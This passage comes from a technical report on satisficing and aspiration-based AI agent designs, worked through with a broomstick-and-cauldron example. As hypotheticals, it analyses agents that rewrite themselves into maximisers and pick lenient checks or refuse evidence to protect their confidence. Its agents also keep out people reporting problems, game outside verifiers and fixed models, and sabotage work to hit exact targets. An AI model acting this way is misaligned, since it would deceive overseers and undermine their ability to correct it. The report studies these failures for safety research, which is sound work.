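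This violates the independence axiom, the principle that a component common to two options shouldn't affect the preference between them. The axiom is one of four conditions in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, along with completeness, transitivity and continuity. An agent whose preferences satisfy all four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function. With two outcomes, expected utility is linear in p, so it always rises, always falls or stays constant. The score min(p, t) rises until p reaches t and then stays constant, so no utility function on outcomes, capped or not, can reproduce it.

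People also violate the independence axiom. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) recalls the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953, a pattern of preferences that theorists usually interpret as such a violation. This pattern is the opposite of the threshold agent's, since people tend to give up some expected value for certainty and the agent gives up none. Violating the axiom does not prove that an agent is irrational. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that the case for requiring rational agents to maximise expected utility is weaker than alignment researchers have often presumed. The violation is a practical problem for the broomstick because the coin toss could be a real event partway through its work.

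### The game show

A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* turned this into a case where a satisficer has to rewrite itself, and Armstrong added a mention of it to the post. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, appears on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, she gets 10.

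Sally knows that once she has won the toss, 9 paperclips will meet her target and she will take them. Before the toss, her expectation as a satisficer is therefore

½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5,

which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for the 10, and so could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Becoming a maximiser meets her target and staying as she is doesn't, so she rewrites herself. This is the case that the word "want" needed. It also shows that satisficing can fail to be reflectively consistent, as *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, a later post by Armstrong, notes.

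The example depends on both of the weaknesses described above. The difference between 9 and 10 matters before the toss, because Sally's average is below target, but not after a win. This is the failure of independence, occurring over time. Once she has won, 9 and 10 are equally acceptable, so she takes the 9 only because she breaks ties in favour of the first adequate offer. If she broke ties in favour of more paperclips, she could stay a satisficer.

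The same thing can happen with checks. Suppose there is an even chance that the well is low or full. If it is low, the broomstick has a 92% chance of success and can do nothing to improve it. If it is full, pouring alone has a 95% chance of success, and one check raises that to about 99.5%. Without the check, the overall chance is 93.5%, which fails the filter. With the check, it is about 95.7%, which passes. So the broomstick must plan to check if the well is full, even though success is already more likely in that case. Once it finds the well full, it could reapply the filter, see that pouring alone now passes, and skip the check. If it foresees this, it has a reason to bind itself in advance, and becoming a maximiser is one way to do that.

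Mathematicians encountered this difficulty in control problems unrelated to AI. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) discusses an example by Haviv in which a system may visit certain states at most 12.5% of the time on average. Half the time, the system enters a part of the problem where it visits them 20% of the time. Otherwise it enters a second part, where it must visit them no more than 5% of the time to keep the average down. Haviv objected that a controller in the second part has already avoided the first, so the first shouldn't restrict it. The 5% limit corresponds to the 98% success rate the broomstick needs with a full well to make up for the 92% it would have had with a low one.

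### Adding costs for effort and impact

The obvious fix is to specify how the agent breaks ties. For example, it could choose the plan that takes the least effort among those with at least a 95% chance of success. Suppose each bucket and each check takes one unit of effort. Pouring six buckets and checking once takes 7 units, plus an occasional repair, while pouring eight buckets takes 8. The broomstick therefore pours six buckets and checks once, without checking again or flooding anything.

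This works well if the agent measures effort properly. Suppose that writing a short program to launch a maximiser takes the broomstick 2 units of effort, making it the best plan. Arbital says a sufficiently advanced human might also build an AI out of laziness, because doing so takes limited effort. To prevent this, the measure would have to include the work done by everything the agent creates. Effort is also a poor guide to harm. A commenter on *Defining a limited satisficer* pointed out that the intuition behind such agents assumes that meddling with the outside world takes a lot of effort. If making ten paperclips and killing everyone takes barely more effort than just making ten paperclips, an agent may settle on whichever plan it finds first.

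A penalty on side effects addresses this more directly. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) seeks a general definition of low impact that would keep even a powerful AI with a simple or dangerous goal from changing the world extensively. But an agent that minimises its impact is a maximiser again, this time of low impact. Arbital warns that such an agent might take strange actions to remove the last traces of its impact, and would be strongly driven to exploit any flaw in how impact is measured.

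A designer can instead set a separate threshold on impact. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), part of the work on agents that aim for a range rather than a maximum, shows how to encode a goal that sets a minimum probability for each desired event and a maximum for each undesired one. The goal "full with probability at least 95%, flooded with probability at most 1%" rules out the flood. But it covers only the listed harms, and it doesn't rank the plans that meet both thresholds.

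### Forbidding the rewrite, or planning everything first

A designer could also penalise self-modification directly. Armstrong thought the ban would have to be exceedingly well programmed to cover every variant, including helpers, outside services and the small maximising steps inside the agent's reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares consider training an AI on practice problems that penalise it for doing more than a task needs. In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict this would be only a superficial fix that would fail as the AI grew more capable and reflected on itself. They offer no experiment to test this prediction, and companies have a commercial reason not to run a large one, because persistent agents sell better.

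Sally can also meet her target without modifying herself, by choosing the strategy "refuse the 9 and take the 10" before the toss and sticking to it. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove a general result of this kind for maximisers. An agent that selects a complete policy at the outset, with a response to every possible observation, never strictly prefers one that involves modifying itself. For any self-modifying policy, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification. The proof assumes that only outward behaviour affects utility, so the two policies have the same expected utility. Since min(E[U], t) depends only on expected utility, the argument appears to carry over to satisficers.

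A threshold on plans removes the agent's need to rewrite itself but still permits it, because the self-modifying policy may tie with the plain one. Armstrong responded that such a satisficer would often behave as a maximiser already. That is true in Sally's game, since only the maximising strategy reaches an expectation of 9 paperclips. But if the losing prize were 9 paperclips instead of 8, the first offer would also give an expectation of 9, and she could take it. A commenter pointed out that the original tie-break still applies wherever several strategies meet the threshold.

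A capable agent also can't realistically plan everything first, because it has to do new thinking as situations arise. Demski and colleagues call their own theorem unsatisfying for this reason, and Armstrong suggested that a satisficer unable to work out every strategy in advance might become a maximiser as a precaution. An agent could take a middle course by keeping track of what its original plan required. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) finds that problems with a constraint on a final probability become consistent over time if the strategy depends on the probability distribution of the state as well as the state itself. A broomstick that kept such a record and found the well full would know that its plan still required a 98% chance of success.

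### Does the result follow from the definition?

The reader who wanted satisfaction moved inside the utility function called Armstrong's post tautological. The reader proposed a utility of 9 if the expected number of paperclips is at least 9, and otherwise the expected number itself. Armstrong took this for a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and the two agreed that they differed only over a word. They seem to have agreed too quickly, because the formula takes an expectation as its input. It is therefore min(E[U], 9), which again puts the cap outside the expectation, and the independence failure shows that no utility function on outcomes is equivalent to it.

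Before the toss in Sally's game, such an agent scores the satisficing strategy at 8.5 and the maximising strategy at 9, so it has the same reason as Sally to rewrite itself. The reader had expected it to be indifferent between staying a satisficer and becoming a maximiser.

An agent that caps utility before taking the expectation would be indifferent to a rewrite, because it counts the 10 paperclips as 9 and expects 8.5 either way. But that agent is already a maximiser, and has a capped maximiser's incentive to keep checking.

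## What a threshold on the agent's own confidence encourages

A plan filter checks a plan once, before the work starts. Under a stopping rule or a credence goal, the broomstick compares the threshold with its current credence, which changes with every reading of the dipstick. Its behavior therefore depends on how evidence changes its credence and how much control it has over the evidence it sees.

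The stopping rule is the simpler of the two. One commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* took "satisficer" to mean an agent that maximises until it meets some criterion and then stops. Statisticians have studied such rules since the 1940s. The cauldron figures below are this report's own illustrations, not published results.

### Checking until the evidence is strong enough

An inspector who decides in advance how many items to test may keep testing long after the answer is clear. The statistician Abraham Wald devised the sequential probability ratio test to avoid this waste in factory quality control. After each item, the inspector calculates how much more probable the results so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. Testing stops as soon as this ratio passes an upper or lower limit.

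*AgentAssay* (2026) applies Wald's test to AI agents, which behave differently from run to run and cost money to test. The test compares the hypothesis that the agent succeeds in at least a proportion θ of runs with the hypothesis that it succeeds in at most θ − δ. Testers who accept a 5% chance of each kind of mistake stop once the results favour either hypothesis by 19 to 1. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer runs on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

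The broomstick starts with a credence of 0.99, or odds of 99 to 1. The check described earlier catches 90% of shortages and never raises a false alarm, so each passed check multiplies the odds by ten. A threshold of 0.9999 requires odds of 9,999 to 1. Two passed checks bring the odds to 9,900 to 1, just short of the threshold, and a third brings them to 99,000 to 1. The broomstick then halts, even if more checks would have no downside.

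| Threshold | Odds required | Passes needed, starting from 99:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99:1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 999:1 | 2 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999:1 | 3 |
| 0.99999 | 99,999:1 | 4 |
| 1 | infinite | no number is enough |

If a check fails, the broomstick goes back to the well, after which its credence is 0.99 again and the count restarts. But it has about a 99% chance of passing three checks in a row on the first attempt. A capped maximiser would carry on forever if checking didn't reduce its utility, so in this case the threshold does what its designer wanted.

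### Thresholds that no evidence can reach

Wald's inspector can also stop by concluding that the batch is bad. The broomstick can stop only at the upper limit, because a failed check leads to more work. Having only one limit does no harm as long as the checks can detect every kind of failure.

Suppose they can't. Of the initial 1% doubt, 0.8% is now the chance of a shortage that the dipstick can detect. The other 0.2% is the chance of a failure it can't detect, such as a hairline crack that will drain the cauldron before 1pm. Passed checks wear away the first part of the doubt and leave the second. After n passes, the credence is

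0.99 / (0.99 + 0.002 + 0.008 × 0.1ⁿ).

| Checks passed | Credence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990000 |
| 1 | 0.997180 |
| 2 | 0.997903 |
| 3 | 0.997976 |
| Any larger number | Below 0.997984 |

Passed checks can't raise the broomstick's credence in success above 0.99 / 0.992, or about 0.998. A broomstick with a threshold of 0.995 stops after one pass, and one with a threshold of 0.999 never stops. In general, if s is the initial probability of success and u is the initial probability of an undetectable failure, the ceiling is s / (s + u).

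On this problem the stopping rule does worse than a capped maximiser with a small penalty per check. With a penalty of 0.001, the maximiser checks once and stops, because a second check would add only about 0.0007 to its chance of success. The stopping rule depends only on the level of the credence, not on what another check could achieve, so the broomstick continues with checks that are practically useless. If it can plan, it also has a reason to obtain an instrument that detects hairline cracks, and then another for whatever the first one misses. This is similar to Bostrom's paperclip story, with a threshold in place of the cap.

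More evidence of the same kind can even lower the agent's confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses police line-ups in which each witness identifies a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It assumes that in 1% of line-ups, bias leads witnesses to pick the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. On these figures, starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses, so no number of them can establish guilt with 95% certainty. With thirteen, the probability falls to about 52%, because thirteen people are very unlikely to agree unless something is wrong with the line-up.

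The broomstick could have the same problem with the dipstick from the first example, which sometimes misreads a full cauldron. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the stick has jammed at "full". Starting from 0.90, the broomstick's credence that the cauldron is full peaks at about 0.9988 after four "full" readings. It then falls, because a working stick would eventually have misread the full cauldron, so a long run of "full" readings suggests a jam. After enough of them, the credence is back near 0.90. A broomstick with a threshold of 0.999 would keep dipping the stick even as the readings became less informative about the water.

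To meet a very high threshold, an agent must also be very confident in its model of the situation. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is unsound, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. Similarly, a broomstick can't reasonably be 99.9999% sure that a cauldron is full if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has misunderstood how cauldrons work, unless the cauldron would almost certainly be full even then.

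An agent that ignored possibilities such as hardware errors would reach its threshold quickly. Gunn and colleagues found that some standard analyses of cryptographic tests, which assume that the hardware makes no errors, underestimate the rate of missed failures by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰. An agent that accounts for such errors may never stop, so making an agent better calibrated could make it check more.

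The practical fix is to add a second condition that ends the work if the agent can't reach the threshold. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), on how many test questions to give a language model, distinguishes rules that stop when a probability crosses a boundary from rules that stop when an estimate is precise enough. It also allows other conditions to end the sampling. For the broomstick, the second condition could be a maximum of five checks, or a rule to halt once another pass would move its credence by less than 0.0001. Under the latter rule, it would halt after two passes in the example with the crack and report a credence of 0.9979. The designer would then have to accept a job finished below the original standard.

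It also matters which claim the agent has to be confident in. *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (2026) studies when to stop sampling a language model's answers to the same question. Sampling stops when there is enough evidence, at a confidence level of 1 − δ, that the leading answer is the one the model gives most consistently. At 95%, this means odds of roughly 19 to 1. A model that makes the same mistake every time will pass easily, and the threshold is reachable because it doesn't depend on whether the answer is right.

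### What a credence goal rewards

A broomstick with a credence goal has a reason to choose its evidence for the effect on its own mind.

Honest evidence limits how far it can get. Let p be the current credence, q the credence after all the checking, and π the chance that q is at least t. As in the first dipstick example, checking leaves the average credence unchanged, so the average of q equals p. The cases where q reaches t contribute at least πt to that average, and the remaining cases can't contribute less than zero. Therefore

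p = E[q] ≥ πt, which gives π ≤ p / t.

This derivation, worked out here for the credence goal, needs only Bayesian updating. If the broomstick starts out 90% sure that the cauldron is full (p = 0.9) and must become 99% sure (t = 0.99), it has at most about a 0.91 chance of reaching the threshold by checking alone. Checking more often or choosing carefully when to stop can't raise that limit, because the broomstick's average credence stays at 0.9 throughout. To do better, it has to pour water. A credence goal therefore still gives the broomstick some reason to fill the cauldron, and if its model is accurate, the cauldrons it ends up 99% sure of will be full at least 99% of the time.

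The problem is that the broomstick would prefer a flawed check to a perfect one. A perfect dipstick would read "full" 90% of the time. To reach the bound of 91%, the broomstick needs a dipstick that always reads "full" for a full cauldron but also does so for one in eleven of those that aren't. After a "full" reading, the broomstick's credence that the cauldron is full is then exactly 0.99. A more accurate stick would make it surer than it needs to be, but would read "full" less often. With a threshold of 0.95, the stick that gives the best chance of reaching it would read "full" for about 47% of cauldrons that aren't.

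Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) found the same effect between two people in *Bayesian Persuasion*. A prosecutor wants a conviction, and a judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both initially put that probability at 0.3. An investigation that revealed the whole truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent, which leads to conviction 60% of the time, or 0.3 / 0.5. Half the people convicted are then innocent, even though the prosecutor has to report the result honestly and the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and updates correctly.

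A broomstick with a credence goal is both sender and receiver. Kamenica and Gentzkow note a strong connection between their model and economic models of people who have preferences over their own beliefs and choose what to find out. A broomstick with only a stopping rule has no preference over its own beliefs. But if it also wants to finish soon, it may still favour lenient checks, because it is more likely to have to return to the well after a strict one.

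### Refusing to look

Once the agent's credence is above the threshold, the only effect checking can have on the goal is to risk lowering the credence below the threshold. The table shows the chance of ending with a credence of 0.95 or above when the broomstick can check but can no longer add water.

| Credence now | Without checking | With a perfect dipstick | Best possible choice of check |
|---|---|---|---|
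| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 1, by not looking |

The broomstick seeks evidence when its credence is 0.94 and avoids it at 0.96, and it may do so even when the evidence would help with the task. Suppose its credence is 0.96 and the well is nearly dry, so that a repair would work only half the time. A perfect check, followed by a repair if necessary and another look, would raise the chance of a full cauldron from 0.96 to 0.98, but it would lower the chance that the broomstick's credence ends above the threshold from 1 to 0.98. A maximiser would make the check, but a broomstick with the credence goal would not.

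A designer might want the agent to stay at or above the threshold instead of just reaching it once. A comment on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* considers a rule that expected utility must never fall below the threshold. Once such an agent reached the threshold, it would "blind itself or turn itself off", because its expected utility would never fall without new information.

Switching off might be a good result for a broomstick that had finished its job, but it would be a bad one for an agent that was supposed to keep watch over the cauldron. Blinding itself seems worse, because the agent could keep acting without knowing what it was doing. An agent protecting its credence would also have a reason to ignore people who come in to report a leak, or to keep them out of the room, because their reports could lower that credence.

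Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, a 2017 design, has a similar incentive. It aims to keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit, so both good and bad news can be unwelcome. Armstrong illustrated this with an agent that wants its credence in some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6. If its credence is already in that range and a video would settle the matter, the agent does best not to watch. If its credence is 0.3, it could ask someone unreliable to watch the video and describe it vaguely, which might give it a 20% chance of landing in the range. By the p/t bound, a carefully designed vague description could raise that chance to 75%. For both agents, information can have negative value even when it is free and accurate.

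A reader suggested that such an agent could go further and rewrite itself to trust a source that always favoured the conclusion it wanted. Armstrong replied that the agent would have to decide this before it was biased, and its unbiased self would expect no gain. This seems right for an agent that judges the rewrite by its present estimate of what will happen in the world. The reply fails for a credence goal, which concerns what the later credence will be. An unbiased broomstick can correctly predict that a biased successor will be 99% sure, which is enough to satisfy the goal. The p/t bound no longer applies, because the successor won't update honestly.

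Human behavior provides some evidence that such incentives are real. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews many cases in which people turn down free and useful information because of how believing it would feel. In one experiment with tests for two types of herpes, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning their result for the first type, and 16% did so for the second, which most participants considered more serious. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18% of those who had taken a test never returned for the result, and 23% of those who never returned gave fear as the reason.

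Besides people who stay away from information, Golman and colleagues describe people who have it in front of them but ignore it, and others who consider it but find fault with the evidence they dislike. A software agent with a credence goal could similarly skip a test, leave its output unread, or decide that a failing test must be faulty. An observer might find the last hard to tell from good judgment, since some failing tests are faulty.

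### Why a maximiser has nothing to fear from free information

By contrast, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 showing that an agent that maximises expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by making a free observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces earlier versions of the theorem to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

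The proof is short. Without looking, the broomstick has to choose one act, such as halting or returning to the well, for every reading the dipstick might give. If it looks first, it can choose the best act for each reading. It can still choose the same act every time, so the extra freedom can't hurt. If the possible readings are E₁, E₂ and so on, then

Σ P(Eₖ) × maxₐ E[U | a, Eₖ] ≥ maxₐ Σ P(Eₖ) × E[U | a, Eₖ].

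The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the reading, as when the well has run dry.

Ahmed and Salow state the conditions in *Don't Look Now*. Looking must be free in every sense, including time and lost opportunities. It must also leave unchanged whatever the success of the available acts depends on, though it may change the agent's beliefs about it. A credence goal breaks this second condition because success consists in the belief itself, which looking can change. A broomstick that avoids the dipstick to maximise its chance of a high credence is therefore not irrational by its own standard.

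Good's theorem is disputed in some cases even for ordinary goals. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with an unmarked dial and one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions. A glance narrows the position down to three, the true one and its two neighbours. If the hand is at 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, and so leans towards "even". If the hand is at 52, the viewer leans towards "odd". Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet on either that pays $1 if it wins will always buy the losing one after looking, and knows this in advance. The example depends on the debatable claim that a person can receive evidence without knowing exactly what it is.

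*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a credence given by the range 0.90 to 0.99 rather than a single number. A real machine could have blurred sensors and imprecise beliefs. But these exceptions require special conditions, whereas a credence goal rewards ignorance whenever the agent's credence is above the threshold and a check might push it below.

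### Who should estimate the probability

If the agent can manipulate its own credence so easily, the estimate of the probability of success could come from a fixed model that the agent can't alter, or from an outside verifier, instead of from the agent itself.

The agent usually knows most about its own work, and its credence is also harder to fake than its raw observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to replace its observations with ones that suggest perfect success. Similarly, a broomstick that scored itself by dipstick readings could paint "full" on the dipstick. If it scored itself by credence, the paint wouldn't raise its score, because it would remember having painted the dipstick. It would also have to alter its memory or its reasoning.

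*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines rewards based on an agent's beliefs, an idea it credits to Bill Hibbard. It uses causal diagrams to model the incentives, assuming that the reward function is fixed and that nothing outside the agent reads its predictive model. Under these assumptions, an agent that ignores how later changes to itself would alter its behaviour has no incentive to influence its future predictive models. An agent that considers those changes may have an incentive to preserve its current model. Both results are more encouraging than the biased successor above. But the paper adds that an agent may still "game" the reward by entering belief states that the reward function misinterprets. A reward for any credence above 0.95 seems especially exposed to this, since one can't tell from the number alone how the agent arrived at it.

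A fixed model would prevent the broomstick from editing the estimator, but not from choosing its inputs. Suppose the dipstick is jammed at "full" and the broomstick has noticed, but the fixed model still treats the dipstick as working as described. A "full" reading would raise the model's estimate from 0.90 to about 0.99. The model gives some probability to a "not full" reading, but the broomstick knows that there won't be one. It can therefore raise the estimate past 0.95 at any time by reading the dipstick, without adding water. The p/t bound holds under the model's probabilities, but it doesn't restrain an agent with information the model lacks. This gap in information is likely to grow as agents become more capable than the models that check them.

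A broomstick that reports to an outside verifier is in the same position as the prosecutor, who doubled the conviction rate just by choosing the investigation, even under a rule of full and honest reporting. The verifier should therefore choose the checks, and preferably carry them out too. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the related point that automatic grading of AI models has to capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming or subversion by the models being tested.

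The agent's incentives also depend on whether it gains anything from the verdict. If a pass earns it a reward, it has a reason to persuade the verifier, and persuading a weak verifier may be easier than doing the task. If the verdict ends the job without rewarding the agent, that reason disappears. But a capped maximiser that can check its work without penalty still expects slightly more utility from continuing, so it might prefer that the verifier not stop it. The verifier can also get stuck below its own threshold. If none of its instruments can detect a hairline crack, it will need a limit on the number of checks as much as the broomstick does.

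## Agent designs with proofs

A designer can also fix the rule by which an agent chooses its actions and prove what follows from it, without relying on an outside verifier. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) describes a simple case, a bandit algorithm that stops exploring as soon as it finds an option above its aspiration level. For each option, the algorithm adds up how far the payoffs have fallen short of the aspiration, and it picks the option with the smallest total. Suppose the aspiration is 0.8. If one option has averaged 0.7 over ten tries and another 0.6 over two, their total shortfalls are 1.0 and 0.4, so the algorithm picks the second option, which it has tried less. An option that averages 0.85 has a negative total that keeps falling with use, so the algorithm stays with it.

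*Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) recounts Tamatsukuri and Takahashi's proof that this algorithm's total expected loss stays finite under specific conditions. The threshold ends the search for information, but the algorithm assumes every payoff is accurate, so it has nothing to verify. An agent that plans over many steps, and could use some of them to check its results, needs a more elaborate design.

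### Aiming for a target instead of a minimum

*SatisfIA*, a project that Jobst Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, develops agents whose goals are aspirations (target values or ranges) instead of quantities to maximise. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected value of some total equal a given number. With the cauldron's 0–1 scoring, the expected total is the probability of success, so an agent with a target of 0.95 must succeed with a probability of exactly 95%. A probability of 99.99% would miss this target, although Arbital's filter would accept it.

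The agent plans with a model of its world that lists the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every next state. Before acting, it works backwards from the end states to find the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve from each state and after each action available there. These ranges are its feasibility intervals.

Suppose a household robot has to bring home 2.5 apples on average. It can stay at home, walk to the market, or take public transport, which gets there before closing time with probability 2/3. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one pack or two. For each action, the robot moves its aspiration of 2.5 to the nearest value the action can achieve.

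| Action | Feasible expected number of apples | Aspiration for that action |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

The robot then picks one action with an aspiration of at most 2.5 and one with an aspiration of at least 2.5, and randomises between them so that the average aspiration is 2.5. If it picks staying at home and walking, it walks with probability 5/6. If it walks, its aspiration at the market is 3, so it buys one pack. The expected number of apples is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

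The robot can also achieve the target by public transport, without a coin toss at home. Its aspiration of 2.5 is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, and it keeps that relative position when the feasible range changes. At the market, the range is 3 to 6, so its new aspiration is 3.75. It buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Since it reaches the market with probability 2/3, the expected number is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

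Heitzig's group proved that this procedure always works if the model's probabilities are correct and the initial target is feasible. The proof assumes a finite world in which no state can recur, and it works backwards from the end states. Randomising between two actions makes their average aspiration equal to the current one. Keeping the relative position also preserves the average, because each end of an action's interval is the average of the corresponding ends of the intervals that could follow.

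An aspiration-based agent also learns before it starts whether its target is achievable. An agent that maximises min(p, t) uses all its resources when a rival lowers its best possible chance of success below the threshold t. In the same position, an aspiration-based agent could report that the task is infeasible, although its designer would have to program it to do so.

### An exact target can still produce extreme behaviour

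A much cruder procedure also hits any feasible target. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start to decide whether to maximise or minimise the total for the whole task. The apple robot would try to buy six apples with probability 2.5/6, or about 42%, and otherwise buy none. An agent told to restore the Earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level could choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set to give the right average temperature.

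The broomstick could flood the workshop with probability 0.95 and smash the cauldron with probability 0.05. If the flood is practically certain to fill the cauldron, this hits the target of 0.95 almost exactly. The theorem alone therefore doesn't make the agent safe, because it guarantees only an average, which a mix of extreme plans can also achieve.

The step-by-step procedure makes moderate plans available but doesn't always choose them. When the target is outside an action's feasible range, the agent moves its aspiration to the nearest end of that range. If it then takes the action, it behaves as a maximiser or a minimiser from that point on. For example, a robot that walks to the market with an aspiration of 3 is minimising, so it buys a single pack of apples, which poses little danger.

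When several plans would succeed, a designer can make the agent safer by influencing which one it chooses. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* suggests several criteria for this choice. One is disordering potential, which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future from a given state if it tried to or if it malfunctioned. Another is how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned from watching people do similar tasks. The paper recommends using such criteria to make some actions more likely than others, rather than strictly minimising any one criterion, because a strict minimiser would exploit any flaw in the measure.

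Simple rules for preventing extreme actions can fail even in tiny worlds. Suppose an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A rule that keeps the agent's aspiration near the middle of the feasible range makes it harvest six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then rest. A rule that keeps each day's harvest small makes it do nothing for four days, then harvest two on the fifth and six on each of the last two. Both rules fail because the agent looks only one step ahead when applying them.

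### Checking with an exact target

The theorem assumes that the agent always observes the true state of its world, so the broomstick would know whether the cauldron is full and have no reason to check. To model checking, one can treat the record of dipstick readings so far as the state, and score each end state by the probability that the cauldron is full given that record. If the number of steps is limited, the records form a finite world in which no state repeats, and the theorem still applies.

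Suppose a broomstick has poured six buckets, which gives it a 0.90 chance of success, and its target is 0.95. If it stops now, its chance stays at 0.90. It could instead make the check described earlier, which catches 90% of shortages, and then make a repair that works 99% of the time. Checking gives it a chance of success between 0.90 and 0.9891, depending on how often it carries out the repair. The target is inside that range, so the broomstick checks.

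The dipstick will reveal a shortage with probability 0.09. Repairing every shortage would overshoot the target, so the broomstick repairs a proportion x of them, where

0.90 + 0.09 × 0.99 × x = 0.95.

This gives x ≈ 0.56. In the other 44% of cases, the broomstick finds that the cauldron is short of water and leaves it that way on purpose.

If the agent has already poured eight buckets, its chance of success is 0.96, and it can only lower that to 0.95 by causing some failures, for instance by emptying the cauldron with a probability of about 1%. The exact target therefore requires sabotage that Arbital's filter only allowed. It removes the pressure to become ever surer, but only by counting extra certainty as an error. That makes sense for apples or room temperature, where too much can be as bad as too little, but much less sense for the chance of doing a job properly.

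### Ranges and several measures at once

An aspiration can also be an interval. The agent carries an interval from step to step and never widens it when picking an action. A similar proof shows that the expected total falls within the original interval. With an interval from 0.95 to 1, the broomstick may repair a shortage every time it finds one, and it can stop after pouring eight buckets without sabotaging anything.

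But this range is again a plan filter, and it permits the flood and the thousand checks. Lowering the upper end to 0.97 rules out a plan that simply floods the workshop, because its chance of success is too high. It also rules out good work, because a check followed by a reliable repair after eight buckets would raise the chance of success to 0.9956. The broomstick could therefore repair only about 28% of the shortages it found. It could still make a thousand checks and ignore the results, since checks without repairs leave the chance of success at 0.96.

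The upper limit is better placed on effort. *SatisfIA* gives the example of an AI butler that makes 100–150 ml of tea at 70–80°C, takes at most ten minutes, spends at most $1 and succeeds with at least 95% probability. This goal caps time and money but not the probability of success. For the broomstick, the goal can also limit the number of checks, as in "full with probability at least 0.95, with at most two checks on average". A plan with eight buckets and no checks meets this goal, but any plan that always makes a thousand checks fails it.

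*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* extends the guarantee to goals of this kind. With d measures, the feasible combinations form a many-sided shape in d dimensions instead of an interval. It can be very complicated, so the algorithm replaces it with a simpler shape whose corners are the results of d + 1 reference policies (a triangle when there are two measures). At each step, the agent shifts and shrinks its aspiration to fit inside the corresponding simpler shape.

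An agent whose aspiration range initially reaches the highest possible value is a satisficer, and could go on to maximise. But as the range shrinks, its upper end may drop below the maximum still achievable, which makes maximising unacceptable. According to the paper, such an agent avoids maximising in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

These guarantees also apply to averages. A broomstick allowed two checks on average could make a thousand checks with a probability of 1 in 500 and none otherwise. The designer can rule this plan out by treating "more than five checks" as an undesired event and limiting its probability to, say, 0.1%. The broomstick could still hand the checking to a machine whose checks aren't counted.

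With such limits, nothing in the goal rewards further checking once the plan is good enough. The designer must still list and measure everything the agent should not overdo. A limit on departure from a default policy might cover some of what the list misses. If the default is a person who would make another dip only 1% of the time, and the broomstick always makes it, the usual measure of departure grows by ln 100, or about 4.6, with each dip, so a thousand dips would add about 4,600.

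### A cap with a large loss beneath it

A very different design keeps a maximiser and a cap but makes the agent allow for an enormous loss. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a learning agent whose true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. The agent nevertheless treats rewards as low as −L as possible, where L is a large number that the designer sets. It has one or more mentors, which can be human operators or trusted AI systems, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future value falls to −1 or below.

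A single choice shows the effect. Suppose L is 99 and the agent's usual routine has a value of 0.99. A novel scheme would raise the value to 1 if it worked but has a probability q of leading to −99. The scheme's expected value is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−99) = 1 − 100q.

This exceeds 0.99 only if q is below 0.0001, so the agent refuses any scheme with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. In general, the limit on q is (1 − v) / (L + 1), where v is the value of the routine.

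| Value of the usual routine | Highest acceptable chance of −99 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 0.9 | 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 |
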